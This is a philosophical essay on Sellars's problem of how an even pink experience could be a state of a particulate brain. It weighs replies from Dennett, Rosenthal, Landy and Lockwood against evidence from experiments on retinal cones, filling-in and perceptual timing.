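Her case is convincing as an interpretation of Sellars, but it gives less support to his remedy. A biologist may describe a heartbeat or a rhythm in the cortex as a self-organizing process and still believe that it consists entirely of molecules moving and reacting. To solve the problem of pink, Sellars needs sensings to be basic, but research on self-organization has not added any sensory quality to the basic ingredients of the world. If anything, this research shows how much new behaviour the known ingredients can produce.

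### Physical in two senses

Whether sensings would be physical depends on a distinction that Sellars had drawn much earlier with the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl and Sellars (1956), in *The concept of emergence*, define two meanings of the word:

- An event or entity is **physical-1** if it belongs in the network of space and time.
- It is **physical-2** if one can define it using only the basic theoretical terms that suffice to describe completely the actual states of the universe before life appeared.

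Electrons are both physical-1 and physical-2, while a soul outside space would be neither. Sellars's sensings are physical-1 because they occur in brains and act on other things there, but they are not physical-2 because a complete description of the lifeless universe would not have needed a term for them. An electric field in the brain is physical in both senses, so it is a quite different candidate for the pink expanse from the sensings Sellars had in mind.

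The second definition leaves room for potentialities. Before brains existed, it may already have been true that sensings would occur if matter were arranged in the right way. Someone could therefore have completely described the actual states of the early universe without being able to tell that sensings of pink would occur.

Meehl and Sellars were answering Stephen Pepper, who tried to prove in 1926 that new qualities of this kind can have no effects. Suppose a law determines the new quality, a, from physical-2 quantities q and r, so that a = g(q, r). A physicist can then replace a with g(q, r) wherever it appears in the equations of nature. Since a no longer appears in the equations, it may seem to have had no effects.

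A made-up example shows why this does not follow. Suppose that in lifeless matter some quantity x always obeys

x = q + r

and that in a brain, where the new quality occurs, it obeys

x = q + r + a, with a = qr.

Substituting for a gives x = q + r + qr. This equation no longer contains a, but it differs from the equation for lifeless matter. If q is 2 and r is 3, then x is 5 in a stone and 11 in a brain. Eliminating a symbol does not show that what it stood for had no effect, or that it was physical-2. Meehl and Sellars concluded that Pepper's proof fails, and that whether any such qualities exist is a question for experiment.

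### Do brains obey the same physics?

If sensings affect what neurons do, then the laws that hold in lifeless matter will give wrong predictions for at least some brains at some times. Sellars could avoid this by supposing that sensings affect only one another, but then they could not help explain why anyone says that the ice is pink. His remedy can therefore be tested in a way that few proposals about consciousness can.

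Nobody has found such a failure. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the flow of sodium and potassium ions through the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre. They had fitted the equations to measurements taken at fixed voltages, and then calculated from them that an impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed was 21.2 metres per second. Physiologists have since described many kinds of neurons with equations of the same type, without needing a term for sensations.

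These results do not quite test Sellars's idea, since there is little reason to expect a sensing of pink in a fibre dissected from a squid. A proper test would follow the particles in the visual cortex of someone looking at something pink and compare their motions with what physics predicts. Nobody can do this, because a human brain contains about 86 billion neurons and physicists cannot calculate the behaviour of even one of them particle by particle.

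The physicist Sean Carroll makes a more general argument in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021). He argues that physicists already know the laws governing the particles and forces that matter in everyday life, and that experiments should already have detected anything else that acts on electrons and nuclei strongly enough to affect a brain. A follower of Sellars can fairly reply that these experiments used lifeless matter, where sensings are not supposed to occur. But then the laws for an electron would have to change when it became part of a suitable brain, and physicists have never found a law that depends in this way on the complexity of an electron's surroundings.

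Carroll treats conscious experience as a higher-level way of talking about purely physical processes. *Consciousness, Emergence, and the Limits of Poetic Naturalism*, a critique of his position, objects that nobody has yet explained how experience emerges from such processes. This is true, and it is the best reason to keep taking Sellars's problem seriously. But the lack of an explanation gives little support to Sellars's remedy, which requires brains to behave differently from the rest of matter.

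Even if physicists found that electrons in the visual cortex obeyed x = q + r + qr, they could adopt the new equation without mentioning pink. They would have learned that brains follow special laws, but they would need a further argument to show that the extra term stands for a sensation. A negative result would be more decisive. Sellars thought that whatever exists makes a difference, so he could not then say that sensings exist but leave everything in the brain as it was.

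## Repeated wallpaper and a newspaper photograph

Sellars added pink processes to the world because he thought something real had to be pink whenever ice looks pink to someone. His critics most often deny this. They hold that the person's brain represents the ice as pink throughout, and that a brain state can do this without being pink or uniform itself. If they are right, neurons can obey ordinary physics and Sellars's pink processes are unnecessary.

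### The words "pink all over"

Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the thing that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. Suppose someone describes an ice cube with the words "pink all over". The vehicle is three words in black ink with blank spaces between them. The content is that the cube is pink in every part, however small. The blank spaces do not stand for gaps in the pink, and cutting the phrase in two does not produce descriptions of two half-cubes.

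Some vehicles do share properties with what they represent. A paint sample represents a colour by having it, and half the sample still represents that colour. The brain might work like this, but a critic of Sellars needs only the point that it might not. The same applies to motion. Dennett (1992) observes in *Filling in Versus Finding Out* that a sentence about the moon's orbit represents continuous motion without being a continuous series of pictures. So the fact that an experience represents something smooth does not by itself show that anything in the brain is smooth.

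James McGilvray, in a 1983 paper that Landy quotes, makes the point with a grammatical comparison. A freshly painted bench may be a century old, because "freshly" describes the painting, not the bench. McGilvray suggests that an experience could likewise be "homogeneously red" without being both homogeneous and red. But a uniformly red wall is red in every part, so "homogeneously" does not ordinarily work like "freshly". McGilvray would have to explain what else it means when applied to an experience.

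### Hundreds of identical portraits

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett imagines walking into a room whose wallpaper repeats one portrait of Marilyn Monroe hundreds of times. People see fine detail only in a small area at the centre of their gaze, so a visitor who glances round the room sees at most a few portraits in detail. Elsewhere her vision is too coarse to distinguish a portrait from a blob of the same outline. Yet the wall looks to her like hundreds of Marilyns, not a few portraits surrounded by blobs.

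Dennett thinks her brain almost certainly does not contain hundreds of detailed copies of the portrait. Her visual system identifies one of them, receives no sign that the rest are different, and in effect labels the rest of the wall "more Marilyns". Her brain represents that there are hundreds of portraits without containing a separate representation of each.

He thinks the brain may treat colour in the same way, and compares several methods of storing a coloured picture. A photographic slide uses dye, a bit-map stores a number for the colour of every point, and a painting-by-numbers outline gives each region a single number. For a pink square of 100 by 100 points, the bit-map contains the number for pink 10,000 times, while the outline needs only the four corners and one number. Both represent the whole square as pink without containing any pink themselves.

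Dennett thinks experiments on "filling-in" should determine whether the brain uses something like a bit-map or something like a single label. He does not think introspection can help, because people can learn from it what their brains represent but not how. He also denies that the brain must eventually turn its code back into colour, since there is nobody inside to look at the result.

The wallpaper example is good evidence that a scene can seem to a person to contain far more detail than her brain has recorded. It is less clear that seeing pink is similar. Sellars could accept everything Dennett says about the wallpaper, because he already divided perception into thinking and sensing. He could assign "more Marilyns" to the thinking and the blurry colours at the edge of the visitor's view to the sensing. This division is plausible. If one portrait in a far corner showed a different blonde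 actress, the visitor would probably not notice until she looked straight at it, so she seems to be assuming what is in that corner rather than seeing it. But a person facing an evenly pink wall does not seem merely to assume that it is pink off to one side. Dennett therefore needs a further argument that the pink, too, is only something like a label.

### Dennett's answer about pink

In *Wondering where the yellow went*, Dennett grants that seeing a thing as pink is "sensuous" in a way that merely believing it to be pink is not, and he thinks this contrast is what makes Sellars's sensings attractive. But according to Landy, Dennett explains the contrast by how the two states are caused. A woman may believe that the ice in the freezer is pink because a friend told her so, whereas the state she enters when she opens the door is caused by light from the ice reaching her eyes. Dennett leaves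 the details to psychologists.

Landy objects that such causal accounts have trouble with odd causal chains. Light from the ice might reach a sensor that whispers "it's pink" into the woman's ear. The ice would then cause her belief without her seeing anything. Dennett could deal with this case by describing the normal route through the eyes more precisely. A more serious difficulty is that things with different histories may be exactly alike now, as a genuine coin and a perfect forgery may be, whereas seeing pink and merely believing that something is pink seem to differ while they are happening. Dennett has to explain what difference the visual route makes to the state it produces.

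In "Qualia Disqualified", a chapter of *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett holds that an "idea of red" is only about a colour, like a discussion of purple, and is not itself coloured, as a blue gown is. He then has to explain how anything could be about red if nothing is red, and he answers that many things are red. On his view, colours are complicated light-reflecting properties of surfaces, or of transparent volumes such as the ice cube, and the brain states that detect these properties have colours as their content.

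Dennett illustrates this with an imaginary machine that compares the red of Santa Claus's suit, seen through its camera, with the red of the American flag in its memory. It has stored the flag's red as number 163 and registers the suit's as 172. It subtracts to get 9 and classifies the suit's red as somewhat deeper. It does this without containing any red pigment. Dennett holds that people have much richer associations with colours, but that the same kind of process happens in them when they make such comparisons from memory.

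If colours are light-reflecting properties, the pink of the ice is not homogeneous, because a thin enough shaving is practically colourless. An experience that represents every part of the ice as pink is therefore mistaken. Dennett can accept this, because a representation can attribute a property that neither it nor its object has. The words "a perfect sphere", for example, may describe a slightly rough ball bearing, though neither the words nor the ball is perfectly spherical.

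Dennett's most controversial claim is that there is no coherent difference between the ice really seeming pink to people and their merely judging that it seems pink. He thinks that anyone who believes there is one has to explain it. But some everyday cases suggest a difference. People sometimes notice the hum of a refrigerator only when it stops, and it then seems to them that they had been hearing it for some time without making any judgment about it. Dennett could reply that they form this impression at the moment the hum stops. That may be right, but it is a substantive claim about memory, which he would also have to defend.

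### Qualities as places in a space

Rosenthal agrees with Dennett that a brain state need not be homogeneous to seem so. Unlike Dennett, he believes that sensations have qualities of their own. In his quality-space theory, he identifies each mental quality by its similarities to and differences from others. The quality involved in seeing orange, for example, lies between those involved in seeing red and seeing yellow.

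In *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, Rosenthal (2025) uses just noticeable differences to locate the qualities. Two colour samples are just noticeably different if a person can tell them apart but could not if they were physically any closer. Researchers measure this statistically, counting two samples as different if the person distinguishes them on, say, half the trials. Starting from any sample, they vary it by the smallest noticeable step in each direction until they reach something the person cannot perceive at all, which marks an edge of the space. This produces a map of the samples the person can distinguish. Rosenthal argues that the person could not tell the samples apart without having a different mental quality for each, so the map also locates the qualities.

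This method does not require anyone to describe an experience. Rosenthal considers that an advantage, because he thinks people judge their own sensations less accurately than they judge the things they see, and nobody can independently check what sensation a person has.

In the discussion that Landy examines, Rosenthal applies the boundary argument to sensations. He concludes that mental colours are ultimately homogeneous and also appear that way to introspection. But he denies that this prevents a sensation from being a state of many separate neurons.

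These claims are compatible if "part" means a part that the person's visual system can mark off by colour. Neurons are not parts of the expanse in this sense. Similarly, every move in a chess game can be legal even though the pieces are made of atoms, which are neither legal nor illegal because they are not moves. On this reading of Rosenthal's theory, "however small" has to mean "down to the smallest differences the person can register". That is weaker than what Sellars meant, but a theory based on discrimination can hardly support a stronger claim.

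Rosenthal thinks Sellars needed the extra premise that a quality's place in the space determines what the quality is like in itself, and not only how it relates to others. He can explain why Sellars believed this only by supposing that Sellars thought sensations are always conscious and so are just as they appear. Rosenthal rejects that assumption because people can respond to differences between stimuli they report not having seen. In *Qualities and Consciousness*, he acknowledges that most philosophers now disagree with him and regard consciousness as built into mental qualities.

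Rosenthal's diagnosis is uncharitable to Sellars, who relied instead on the claim that the sensation takes over its content from the pink ice cube. But Rosenthal seems right about how much of that content carries over to the sensation. Sellars introduced sensations to explain why people respond differently to red and blue things, and in a passage Landy quotes, he requires sensations to resemble and differ from one another in ways that correspond to how colours do. Brain states can meet that requirement without being pink or unbroken.

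A follower of Sellars may complain that a map of similarities leaves out what pink itself is like. Rosenthal answers that nobody has shown why each quality must be describable on its own, and that many things are best understood through their relations. This is a fair reply to the demand for a description. It is harder to say whether such a map also explains why anyone experiences pink, since a list of numbers could record the same similarities.

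Austen Clark, another philosopher who has developed the idea of quality space, answered Sellars in *The Particulate Instantiation of Homogeneous Pink* (*Synthese*, volume 80, issue 2, 1989). As the title indicates, he holds that a system of particles can have the homogeneous pink that Sellars thought it could not. He returns to the subject in the opening chapter of *A Theory of Sentience* (2000), where he starts with quality space and asks whether sensory qualities are intrinsic or relational.

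Just noticeable differences suggest one way separate parts can appear continuous. A strip of 200 narrow bands could shade from red to yellow, with each band differing from the next by less than a person can notice. A viewer could easily distinguish the tenth band from the hundredth, but she would see no borders, so the strip would look continuous. A brain with a limited number of colour states could likewise represent a sunset without apparent steps. This explains why the viewer notices no gaps, but it does not explain the colour, because the bands are already coloured.

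### Landy's appeal to the conditions of experience

Landy accepts Rosenthal's argument that people represent sensations as homogeneous, but rejects the suggestion that sensations might not really be homogeneous. He adds a step to his extended version of the boundary argument. This step, also drawn from Kant, is that if people must represent every object as having a certain feature, they cannot make sense of an object that lacks it.

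This step depends on what "really" means. Landy thinks that for Kant and Sellars an object is always an object of some way of representing. People can contrast the way they now represent a sensation with a better way, but not with the sensation as it is apart from every way of representing it. If every possible way of representing a sensation includes homogeneity, Rosenthal has nothing to contrast it with. Landy claims only that nobody can conceive of anything actually fitting the term "non-homogeneous", not that the term is contradictory.

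Landy grants that the argument now depends on large claims about the limits of thought instead of Sellars's claims about colour, and some readers will find these even less plausible. His reply also faces a dilemma about neurons. Physiologists seem to represent the brain as separate cells made of separate molecules. If they can do so while giving each molecule some quality throughout, then Landy's condition applies to brains as much as to experiences, so it does not distinguish them. If they cannot, then nobody can conceive of the particles that physicists describe, although physicists calculate with them every day. Landy concludes that a materialism of particles is untenable, but the success of particle physics is at least as good a reason to doubt his condition.

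### Dots seen from a distance

Lockwood disagrees with the philosophers discussed so far about where the explanation of smoothness can come from. He explains his position with a black-and-white newspaper photograph. A casual reader sees lines, edges and patches of grey, but a magnifying glass shows an array of black dots of various sizes on white paper. The dots correspond to the movements of ions and other small events in the brain, and the greys correspond to the experience.

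The photograph itself is not puzzling. If a newspaper prints 85 rows of dots to the inch, neighbouring rows are about 0.3 millimetres apart. A person with normal sight can separate details about a sixtieth of a degree apart, so from more than about a metre away she cannot make out the rows and sees only grey. According to Lockwood, she perceives the page through a mental representation, which comes at the end of a chain of causes that begins with light from the paper. Some information about the dots is lost along the way, and her visual system may smooth the rest.

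Lockwood calls it incoherent to explain the smoothness of experience in the same way, by supposing that the mind looks at the brain from too far away to see the cells. On his view, the mind is the relevant brain activity, so it cannot look at that activity from a distance.

An opponent may reply that distance is only a metaphor, and that a person could be aware of her brain states through further representations that leave out the detail. Lockwood denies that these further representations exist. He thinks people introspect by attending to the representations they already have instead of to the things represented, and that this requires no extra inward sense. He compares this to watching tennis on television. A viewer can turn her attention from the players to the picture, perhaps because she is wondering whether to adjust the contrast, without needing a second television.

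The comparison doesn't establish his point. The viewer sees the screen through a mental representation of it, which is why she sees smooth colours and not the tiny red, green and blue elements that produce them. If introspection were like attending to the picture on a screen, it too could miss the details.

Another objection appeals to large-scale properties such as liquidity. These are real features of the world, so perhaps people are aware of similar features of their brain activity without being aware of the cells. Lockwood answers that water is liquid entirely because of what its molecules do, and concludes that someone can notice the liquidity but miss the molecules only through a representation that leaves out the molecules. But this answer assumes that anyone directly aware of a property must also be aware of whatever underlies it, and Lockwood later allows that a person might be directly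 aware of some aspects of a brain region and not of others.

### Where the regress stops

Lockwood also argues that further representations would not help even if they existed. In steps:

1. The brain state underlying an experience of even grey consists of many separate events.
2. Suppose it seems even because the person is aware of it through a further representation that omits the separate events.
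3. The further representation is also a brain state, so it too consists of many separate events.
4. If it seems even only because of yet another representation, the same question arises about that one.
5. If the series ends, the person is directly aware of some brain state made of separate events, and nothing explains why it seems even.

The argument works against anyone who thinks that a representation makes things seem even by appearing even to an inner observer. But a representation need not have an observer. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room warms and switches off the heating without anyone looking at it. If a brain state makes the page seem grey because it has the content "even grey" and affects what the person thinks and does, she doesn't have to be aware of that state as well. Steps 4 and 5 then don't follow from step 3. Rosenthal has a theory of consciousness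 of this form, on which a sensation is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about it, and the thought need not itself be conscious.

Lockwood would say that content and effects cannot explain felt quality, because a system could have the same effects with different feelings or none. He may be right, but that is a separate argument against functionalism, and the regress depends on it. He also says that the grain problem presupposes direct awareness of some part or aspect of the brain, with no representation in between. On that assumption, consciousness can only select from what is in the brain and cannot smooth it.

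Lockwood must therefore assume that introspection shows at least some features of a brain state as they are. Dennett and Rosenthal must assume that introspection, too, only represents the state, and so can be wrong about whether it has parts. Their assumption is easier to defend for homogeneity, since people are often unsure or mistaken about details of their own experience, and a brain would gain little from keeping track of its individual cells.

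It is harder to defend for the pink itself. The printed words "pink all over" have the right content but presumably involve no experience of pink, so Dennett and Rosenthal need to explain what else a brain state has when someone sees pink. Dennett points to the state's history and its many effects on thought and behaviour. Rosenthal points to how its quality relates to other qualities and to the person's thoughts about the state. If neither answer is enough, we still have to explain why there is any experience at all, and we would have to explain that even if every neuron were pink.

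## A uniform patch of colour in vision experiments

Both sides accept that when a person experiences an even colour, something in the body is uneven. Vision scientists have measured this unevenness in the retina, the layer of light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye, and in the visual cortex. Lockwood's problem concerns the brain state that he identifies with the experience, so recordings from the cortex are more relevant to it than facts about the retina. But the experiments on the retina are more exact, because researchers can see its cells in a living person and stimulate them one at a time.

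### A mosaic of three kinds of cone

People see colour in daylight with cells called cones, and most people have three types. L cones respond best to long wavelengths of light, M cones to middle wavelengths and S cones to short ones. No cone can register colour by itself, because a dim light that it absorbs well affects it in the same way as a bright light that it absorbs poorly. The visual system has to compare the responses of different types of cone, which lie next to one another. So even when uniform light falls on the retina, no single point there carries the information about the light's colour.

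The cones are also arranged irregularly. Hofer, Singer and Williams (2005), in *Different sensations from cones with the same photopigment*, mapped small patches of retina about one degree from the centre of gaze in five people with normal colour vision. Chance largely determines the type of each cone, so cones of one type often form clumps. One subject had 2.7 M cones for every L cone, while another had 16.5 L cones for every M cone. S cones made up about 5 per cent of the total.

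These differences hardly affect how large patches look. 580-nanometre light looks yellow both to the subject with 16.5 L cones for every M cone and to one with almost equal numbers of each. Williams's team at the University of Rochester found that the numbers of colour-sensitive cones can differ up to 40-fold between people who appear to see colours the same way.

Hofer and colleagues call the grain of the mosaic "remarkably invisible in perceptual experience", but it sometimes shows in very fine black-and-white patterns, which can seem to contain splotches of colour. Neighbouring cones receive different amounts of light from such a pattern, and the visual system mistakes some of these differences for differences in colour.

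The very centre of the retina has no S cones, yet a large blue patch does not seem to have a hole at the point where one is looking. Brainard (2008) describes evidence that signals from L and M cones influence how that part of the patch looks, as if the visual system were estimating what the missing cones would have registered.

### Flashes on single cones

To find out what one cone contributes, researchers have to overcome the eye's blur, which spreads a tiny spot of light over a dozen or more cones. Hofer and colleagues corrected the blur with adaptive optics, a technique astronomers also use to sharpen telescope images. Their flashes were about a third of an arcminute wide (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), less than half the width of a cone. They lasted under four thousandths of a second and were barely bright enough to see.

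The five subjects named the colour of each flash. At 550 nanometres, where only L and M cones respond appreciably, every subject needed "white" and at least five hue names to describe the flashes. The subject with very few M cones called 56 per cent of the flashes white and 42 per cent red. Hofer and colleagues calculated that fewer than a quarter of the flashes he saw could have affected an L cone and an M cone together, so joint stimulation cannot account for all the flashes he called white. They concluded that cones with the same pigment can produce different sensations.

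Earlier researchers could not choose which cone a flash would hit. Sabesan, Schmidt and colleagues (2016), in *The elementary representation of spatial and color vision in the human retina*, tracked eye movements so that they could aim at cones they had already classified. They tested 273 L and M cones in two men, using half-second flashes of 543 nanometres. The men called 61.8 per cent of the flashes they saw white, 22.5 per cent red and 15.7 per cent green. Their answers for each cone were fairly consistent, even when it was retested months later, and 196 of the 273 cones produced "white" more often than any other answer.

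A large patch of the same light looks green. The sensations that cones produce individually need not be parts of the experience they produce together, so the experience of a green patch need not consist of many small white sensations with a few red and green ones among them. When light falls on a single cone, the surrounding cones keep responding to the grey background, so the brain receives a different pattern of signals from the one a green patch produces.

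The results bear on Sellars's claim that every part of a coloured expanse has a colour, however small the part. If an experimenter shrinks a green patch until it covers one cone, it will often look white before it becomes invisible. Slightly larger spots behave similarly. Greene, Pandiyan and colleagues (2025), in *Local variations in L/M ratio influence the detection and color naming*, tested two of their own team with brief square flashes at 57 places on the retina. Each flash covered about four or five cones. Of the flashes the two men saw, they called 90.5 per cent colourless at 543 nanometres and 58.2 per cent at 680 nanometres, light that looks deep red in a larger patch.

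Most of these flashes were faint, and brighter ones looked coloured more often. The researchers also estimated that the odds of seeing the expected colour were about 5.5 times higher where L and M cones were equally common than where all the cones were of one type. Sabesan and colleagues had found no such advantage for single cones. Ten of the cones they tested had only neighbours of the opposite type, and all ten still produced mostly white. Perhaps a mixed neighbourhood helps only when the light reaches several of the cones in it.

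This may seem similar to the pink ice cube, whose thinnest shavings are practically colourless. But a shaving absorbs the same light whether or not it is part of the cube, while a small region of the visual field can look green inside a green patch and white by itself. A defender of Sellars can therefore say that the region really is green when it is part of the patch. This is a problem for the defender, because the argument about tiny regions of the cube assumed that a region's colour does not depend on its surroundings, and the colours people see clearly do depend on them, at least causally.

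### A new colour from separate doses of light

Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, used similar methods to produce a whole square of colour. The square was 0.9 degrees wide, roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length, and appeared four degrees to one side of where the subject was looking. The researchers had classified between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in that part of each subject's retina. A laser then delivered about 100,000 tiny doses of light a second, aimed at individual cones, while the system compensated for eye movements. Three of the five subjects were team members who did not know which condition they were seeing.

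In ordinary life, any light that stimulates M cones also stimulates L cones, S cones or both. When Fong and colleagues aimed the laser only at M cones, their subjects saw a blue-green of unprecedented saturation, which the researchers named "olo". The subjects made 222 colour matches, for olo and other colours. They had to add white to olo before it matched even the purest natural blue-green, light of almost a single wavelength, which shows that olo lies outside the normal range of colours. When the researchers deliberately aimed each dose two cones away from its target, the square looked the ordinary colour of the laser.

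The centres of neighbouring cones were 1.5 to 1.8 arcminutes apart, depending on the subject. In one man, the spacing was 1.6 arcminutes and 32 per cent of the cones were M cones, the targets for olo. If his M cones were spread evenly, neighbouring ones would have been about 1.6/√0.32, or 2.8, arcminutes apart. The olo square covered about 1,300 of his cones, so his experience of olo came from doses of light aimed at only about 400 separate points.

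Subjects sometimes saw parts of the square in the laser's own colour, as one would expect where doses had missed their targets. The researchers told them to match the colour least like the laser's. Fong and colleagues mention this patchiness but not separate dots of blue-green. However, they asked subjects to match, name and rate colours, not to say whether the square looked smooth or grainy.

The experiment shows that a colour can appear across a whole square even though the laser aims at separate points and many of the doses miss their targets. It does not show that the subjects overlooked gaps they could have seen. The researchers estimate that neighbouring cones captured two-thirds of the light that cones absorbed, so the spaces between the targets were far from dark. People also see less detail four degrees from the centre of gaze than at the centre.

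A more accurate laser would not show whether the experienced square has smallest parts. Suppose a woman's experience of olo consists of many smallest parts, all the same colour and with no borders between them. She would match, name and rate the square exactly as she would if her experience could be divided endlessly. Experimenters can measure the smallest difference she notices, but if she notices no parts, that could be because there are none or because they are all alike. Any experiment that relies on what people can tell apart has this limitation.

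The doses also had to keep changing. As the eye drifted, cones moved into and out of the square, and the system switched their stimulation on or off about 1,000 times a second. When the researchers kept the stimulation of every cone constant, the colour faded and vanished in less than ten seconds. So people need changing signals to keep seeing a colour that looks constant.

### The blind spot and fading figures

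The Swiss physician Ignaz Troxler described fading of this kind in 1804. If a person stares at one point for several seconds, a faint shape off to one side may disappear. The colour or pattern around the shape seems to take its place, so she does not see a hole there. Weil and Rees (2011), in *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in*, use the term "filling-in" for this and other cases in which the visual system interpolates across a region where information is absent.

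Each eye has a permanent blind spot where the optic nerve leaves it, because that area has no light-sensitive cells. With one eye closed, a person therefore receives no signals from a region of the visual field several degrees wide, but she still sees an evenly pink wall as pink all over.

Researchers disagree about how this happens. Neurons may actively produce a signal for the missing region, or the brain may ignore the region, so that the person notices nothing missing because nothing in her brain registers a gap. *Illusory Contours over Pathological Retinal Scotomas* describes evidence for both views. *Lateral modulation of orientation perception in center-surround sinusoidal stimuli* cites several studies that support an active process, having found activity in the part of the early visual cortex that corresponds to the blind spot. But activity there need not represent pink at every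 point, so these findings do not yet show that the brain contains anything like an even copy of the wall.

### Does activity spread across the cortex?

The early visual areas of the cortex are laid out like maps, with neighbouring cells responding to neighbouring parts of the scene. So as pink seems to spread into a region, activity that stands for pink might spread across the corresponding part of the map. Neuroscientists call this isomorphic filling-in. In symbolic filling-in, the alternative, some other part of the brain registers that the region is uniform, and nothing spreads across the map. Dennett thought that experiments should decide between such possibilities.

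De Weerd, Gattass and colleagues (1995) reported some of the best evidence for the isomorphic view in *Responses of cells in monkey visual cortex during perceptual filling-in*. They recorded from cells in monkeys looking at a textured field with a hole in it. When a person stares steadily to one side of such a hole, it seems to fill with the surrounding texture within seconds. Although the picture had not changed, cells in the second and third visual areas, V2 and V3, gradually fired faster, while cells in the first area, V1, did not.

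De Weerd and colleagues proposed that inhibition was wearing off. Neurons normally inhibit one another, and if this effect weakens with time, cells will fire faster even when no signal has reached them from the surrounding texture. Another natural interpretation is that signals for the texture were spreading into the hole.

Rüdiger von der Heydt and colleagues obtained a result in 2003 that fits the isomorphic view less well. *Inattentive Perception, Time, and the Incomprehensibility of Consciousness* gives the example of a small green spot inside a large yellow one. If the border of the green spot stays fixed on the retina, the green soon fades and the viewer sees uniform yellow. Yet in such cases, colour-selective cells in monkeys keep responding to the green, though more weakly than at borders. If activity for yellow had replaced activity for green across the map, these cells should have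 stopped responding.

The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because one concerns texture and the other colour, and filled-in colour might appear only in areas later than those containing these cells. An experiment by Hong and Tong supports this suggestion. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen, to compare real coloured surfaces with the illusory ones people see in certain afterimages. According to *A Compound Computational Model for Filling-In Processes Triggered by Edges*, they found similar responses to the two only in V3 and the fourth visual area, V4. But fMRI averages over many neurons, so similar responses do not imply that individual cells were evenly active.

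*Hierarchical brain dynamics supporting visual perceptual transitions* (Levinson, Waitt and colleagues, 2026) looked directly for spreading. Its 29 participants stared at the middle of a grey disc on a purple background of equal apparent brightness. In 86 per cent of trials they reported that the disc and background had merged into one uniform colour, on average after about eight seconds. Everyone said afterwards that the final colour was a mixture of the two, so the uniform colour they saw was nowhere on the screen.

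This is a version of the uniformity illusion, which also occurs with many visual features other than colour. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* describes Otten and colleagues' original 2017 experiments, in which shapes, textures and movements near the edge of the view came to look like those at the centre.

Levinson and colleagues made the disc flicker 64 times a second and the background 56 times a second, both too fast for anyone to notice. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity, to look for the same two rhythms in the visual cortex. If activity spread from the disc's part of the map into the background's part, the 64-hertz rhythm should become relatively stronger there. The two signals might also interact and produce a third rhythm at 8 hertz, the difference between their frequencies.

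Neither happened. Shortly before participants reported a uniform colour, both rhythms became stronger in both parts of the map, which suggests that the whole visual cortex had become more excitable. The 8-hertz rhythm became weaker. Levinson and colleagues conclude that filling-in is probably symbolic, and propose that the brain infers that the border is gone when the evidence for it weakens.

This is good evidence against one kind of spreading, in which signals from the eyes pass sideways from cell to cell across the map. It does not rule out every isomorphic theory because, as the researchers acknowledge, later areas might send signals back and produce an even pattern on the map in another form that their method could not detect. Their evidence for an inference is weaker than their evidence against spreading. It comes mainly from changes in the motor cortex about a second before participants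 pressed a button. Everyone pressed with the right hand, so preparation for the movement may explain part of these changes.

Even if a future experiment found activity spreading evenly across the map, the cells would still be separate, and each would fire in brief, separate impulses. Neighbouring regions of the experience would correspond to neighbouring groups of cells, which is a structural match on a coarse scale, but nothing on the map would be uniform in every part, however small. Anyone who requires a physical counterpart that is uniform in this way will have to look for something other than firing cells, such as the electric fields around them. If filling-in is symbolic, the early visual areas lack even the coarse match, and a person can see an even expanse while the cells that map it respond unevenly.

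### Smoothness in time

The disc in Levinson and colleagues' experiment went from black to twice its apparent brightness and back 64 times a second, and people saw a steady grey. Experience therefore seems smooth in time, as well as in space, even when the input is not. Some scientists think experience itself comes in separate steps, like the frames of a film.

*Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* uses an illusion called the colour phi phenomenon as one of its main pieces of evidence. Two discs of different colours flash one after the other in different places, and the viewer sees a single disc that moves across and changes colour on the way. The paper points out that nobody can predict the direction or the new colour before the second disc appears. The visual system must therefore work out the movement and colour change after the second disc has appeared.

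Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), in *Building perception block by block*, explain this with a two-stage theory in which unconscious processing is continuous and a conscious percept occurs only when a stretch of processing is complete. *Consciousness Without Content* gives a range of 100 to 500 milliseconds for this kind of processing, which would allow between two and ten percepts a second. Each percept could represent continuous motion, as Dennett's sentence about the moon's orbit does, so a dive from a cliff could look smooth even to people who had only a few percepts of it.

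Defenders of continuous experience reply that their theories can explain the same illusions. The brain may combine signals over a short, continuously sliding period, so that what a person sees at any moment depends on signals from slightly earlier. Doerig and colleagues argue that simple versions of this idea fail to explain apparent motion. Even if they are right, the failure of simple continuous theories would not be direct evidence of separate frames. *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism* quotes the researcher White, who doubts that anyone knows what such evidence would look like.

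His doubt is easy to understand. A person conscious at only four moments in every second would not experience the intervals between them, so she could not report that anything was missing.

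## A violin note in a physical brain

A person who was conscious only at separate moments might still say that a long violin note sounded continuous. Dennett and Rosenthal could accept her report without looking for anything continuous in her brain, because they think introspection only represents brain states and can misrepresent them. Lockwood cannot explain the report so easily, because he thinks that when she attends to the sound, she is aware of part of her brain as it is in itself.

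He therefore accepts a form of Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only structure and that experience reveals, or depends on, what has that structure. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed the view in the 1920s.

### What physics leaves out

Physicists describe an electron's charge by how the electron affects other charged things and how those things affect it. They describe its mass by how strongly it resists acceleration and attracts other masses. Russell concluded that people know every physical attribute only as whatever occupies a certain place in a system of causes. In the same way, an organization chart with the names removed shows that the treasurer reports to the chair and supervises two clerks, but not who the treasurer is or what she is like.

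Russell suggested that people also know one small part of the physical world in another way. If experiences are brain states, then someone who feels an itch or hears middle C on a piano already knows what occupies a few of the places on the chart. Lockwood calls this an inversion of Smart's theory. On Russell's view, it is the physiologist, not the person reporting an experience, who says only that something is going on. The person having the experience knows what it is.

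Russellian monism can accommodate the pink of an experience without changing physics. Sellars added pink processes to the ones physics already describes, and neurons containing them would have to behave in unusual ways. On the Russellian view, pink may be the nature of some event that physiologists already describe in their own terms.

But a Russellian monist who trusts introspection cannot use the easiest explanation of the mismatch between experience and brain, which is that the smoothness of the violin note is a mere appearance. As Lockwood argued with the newspaper photograph, the mind cannot view its own brain activity from a distance. So something in the listener's brain must have that smoothness.

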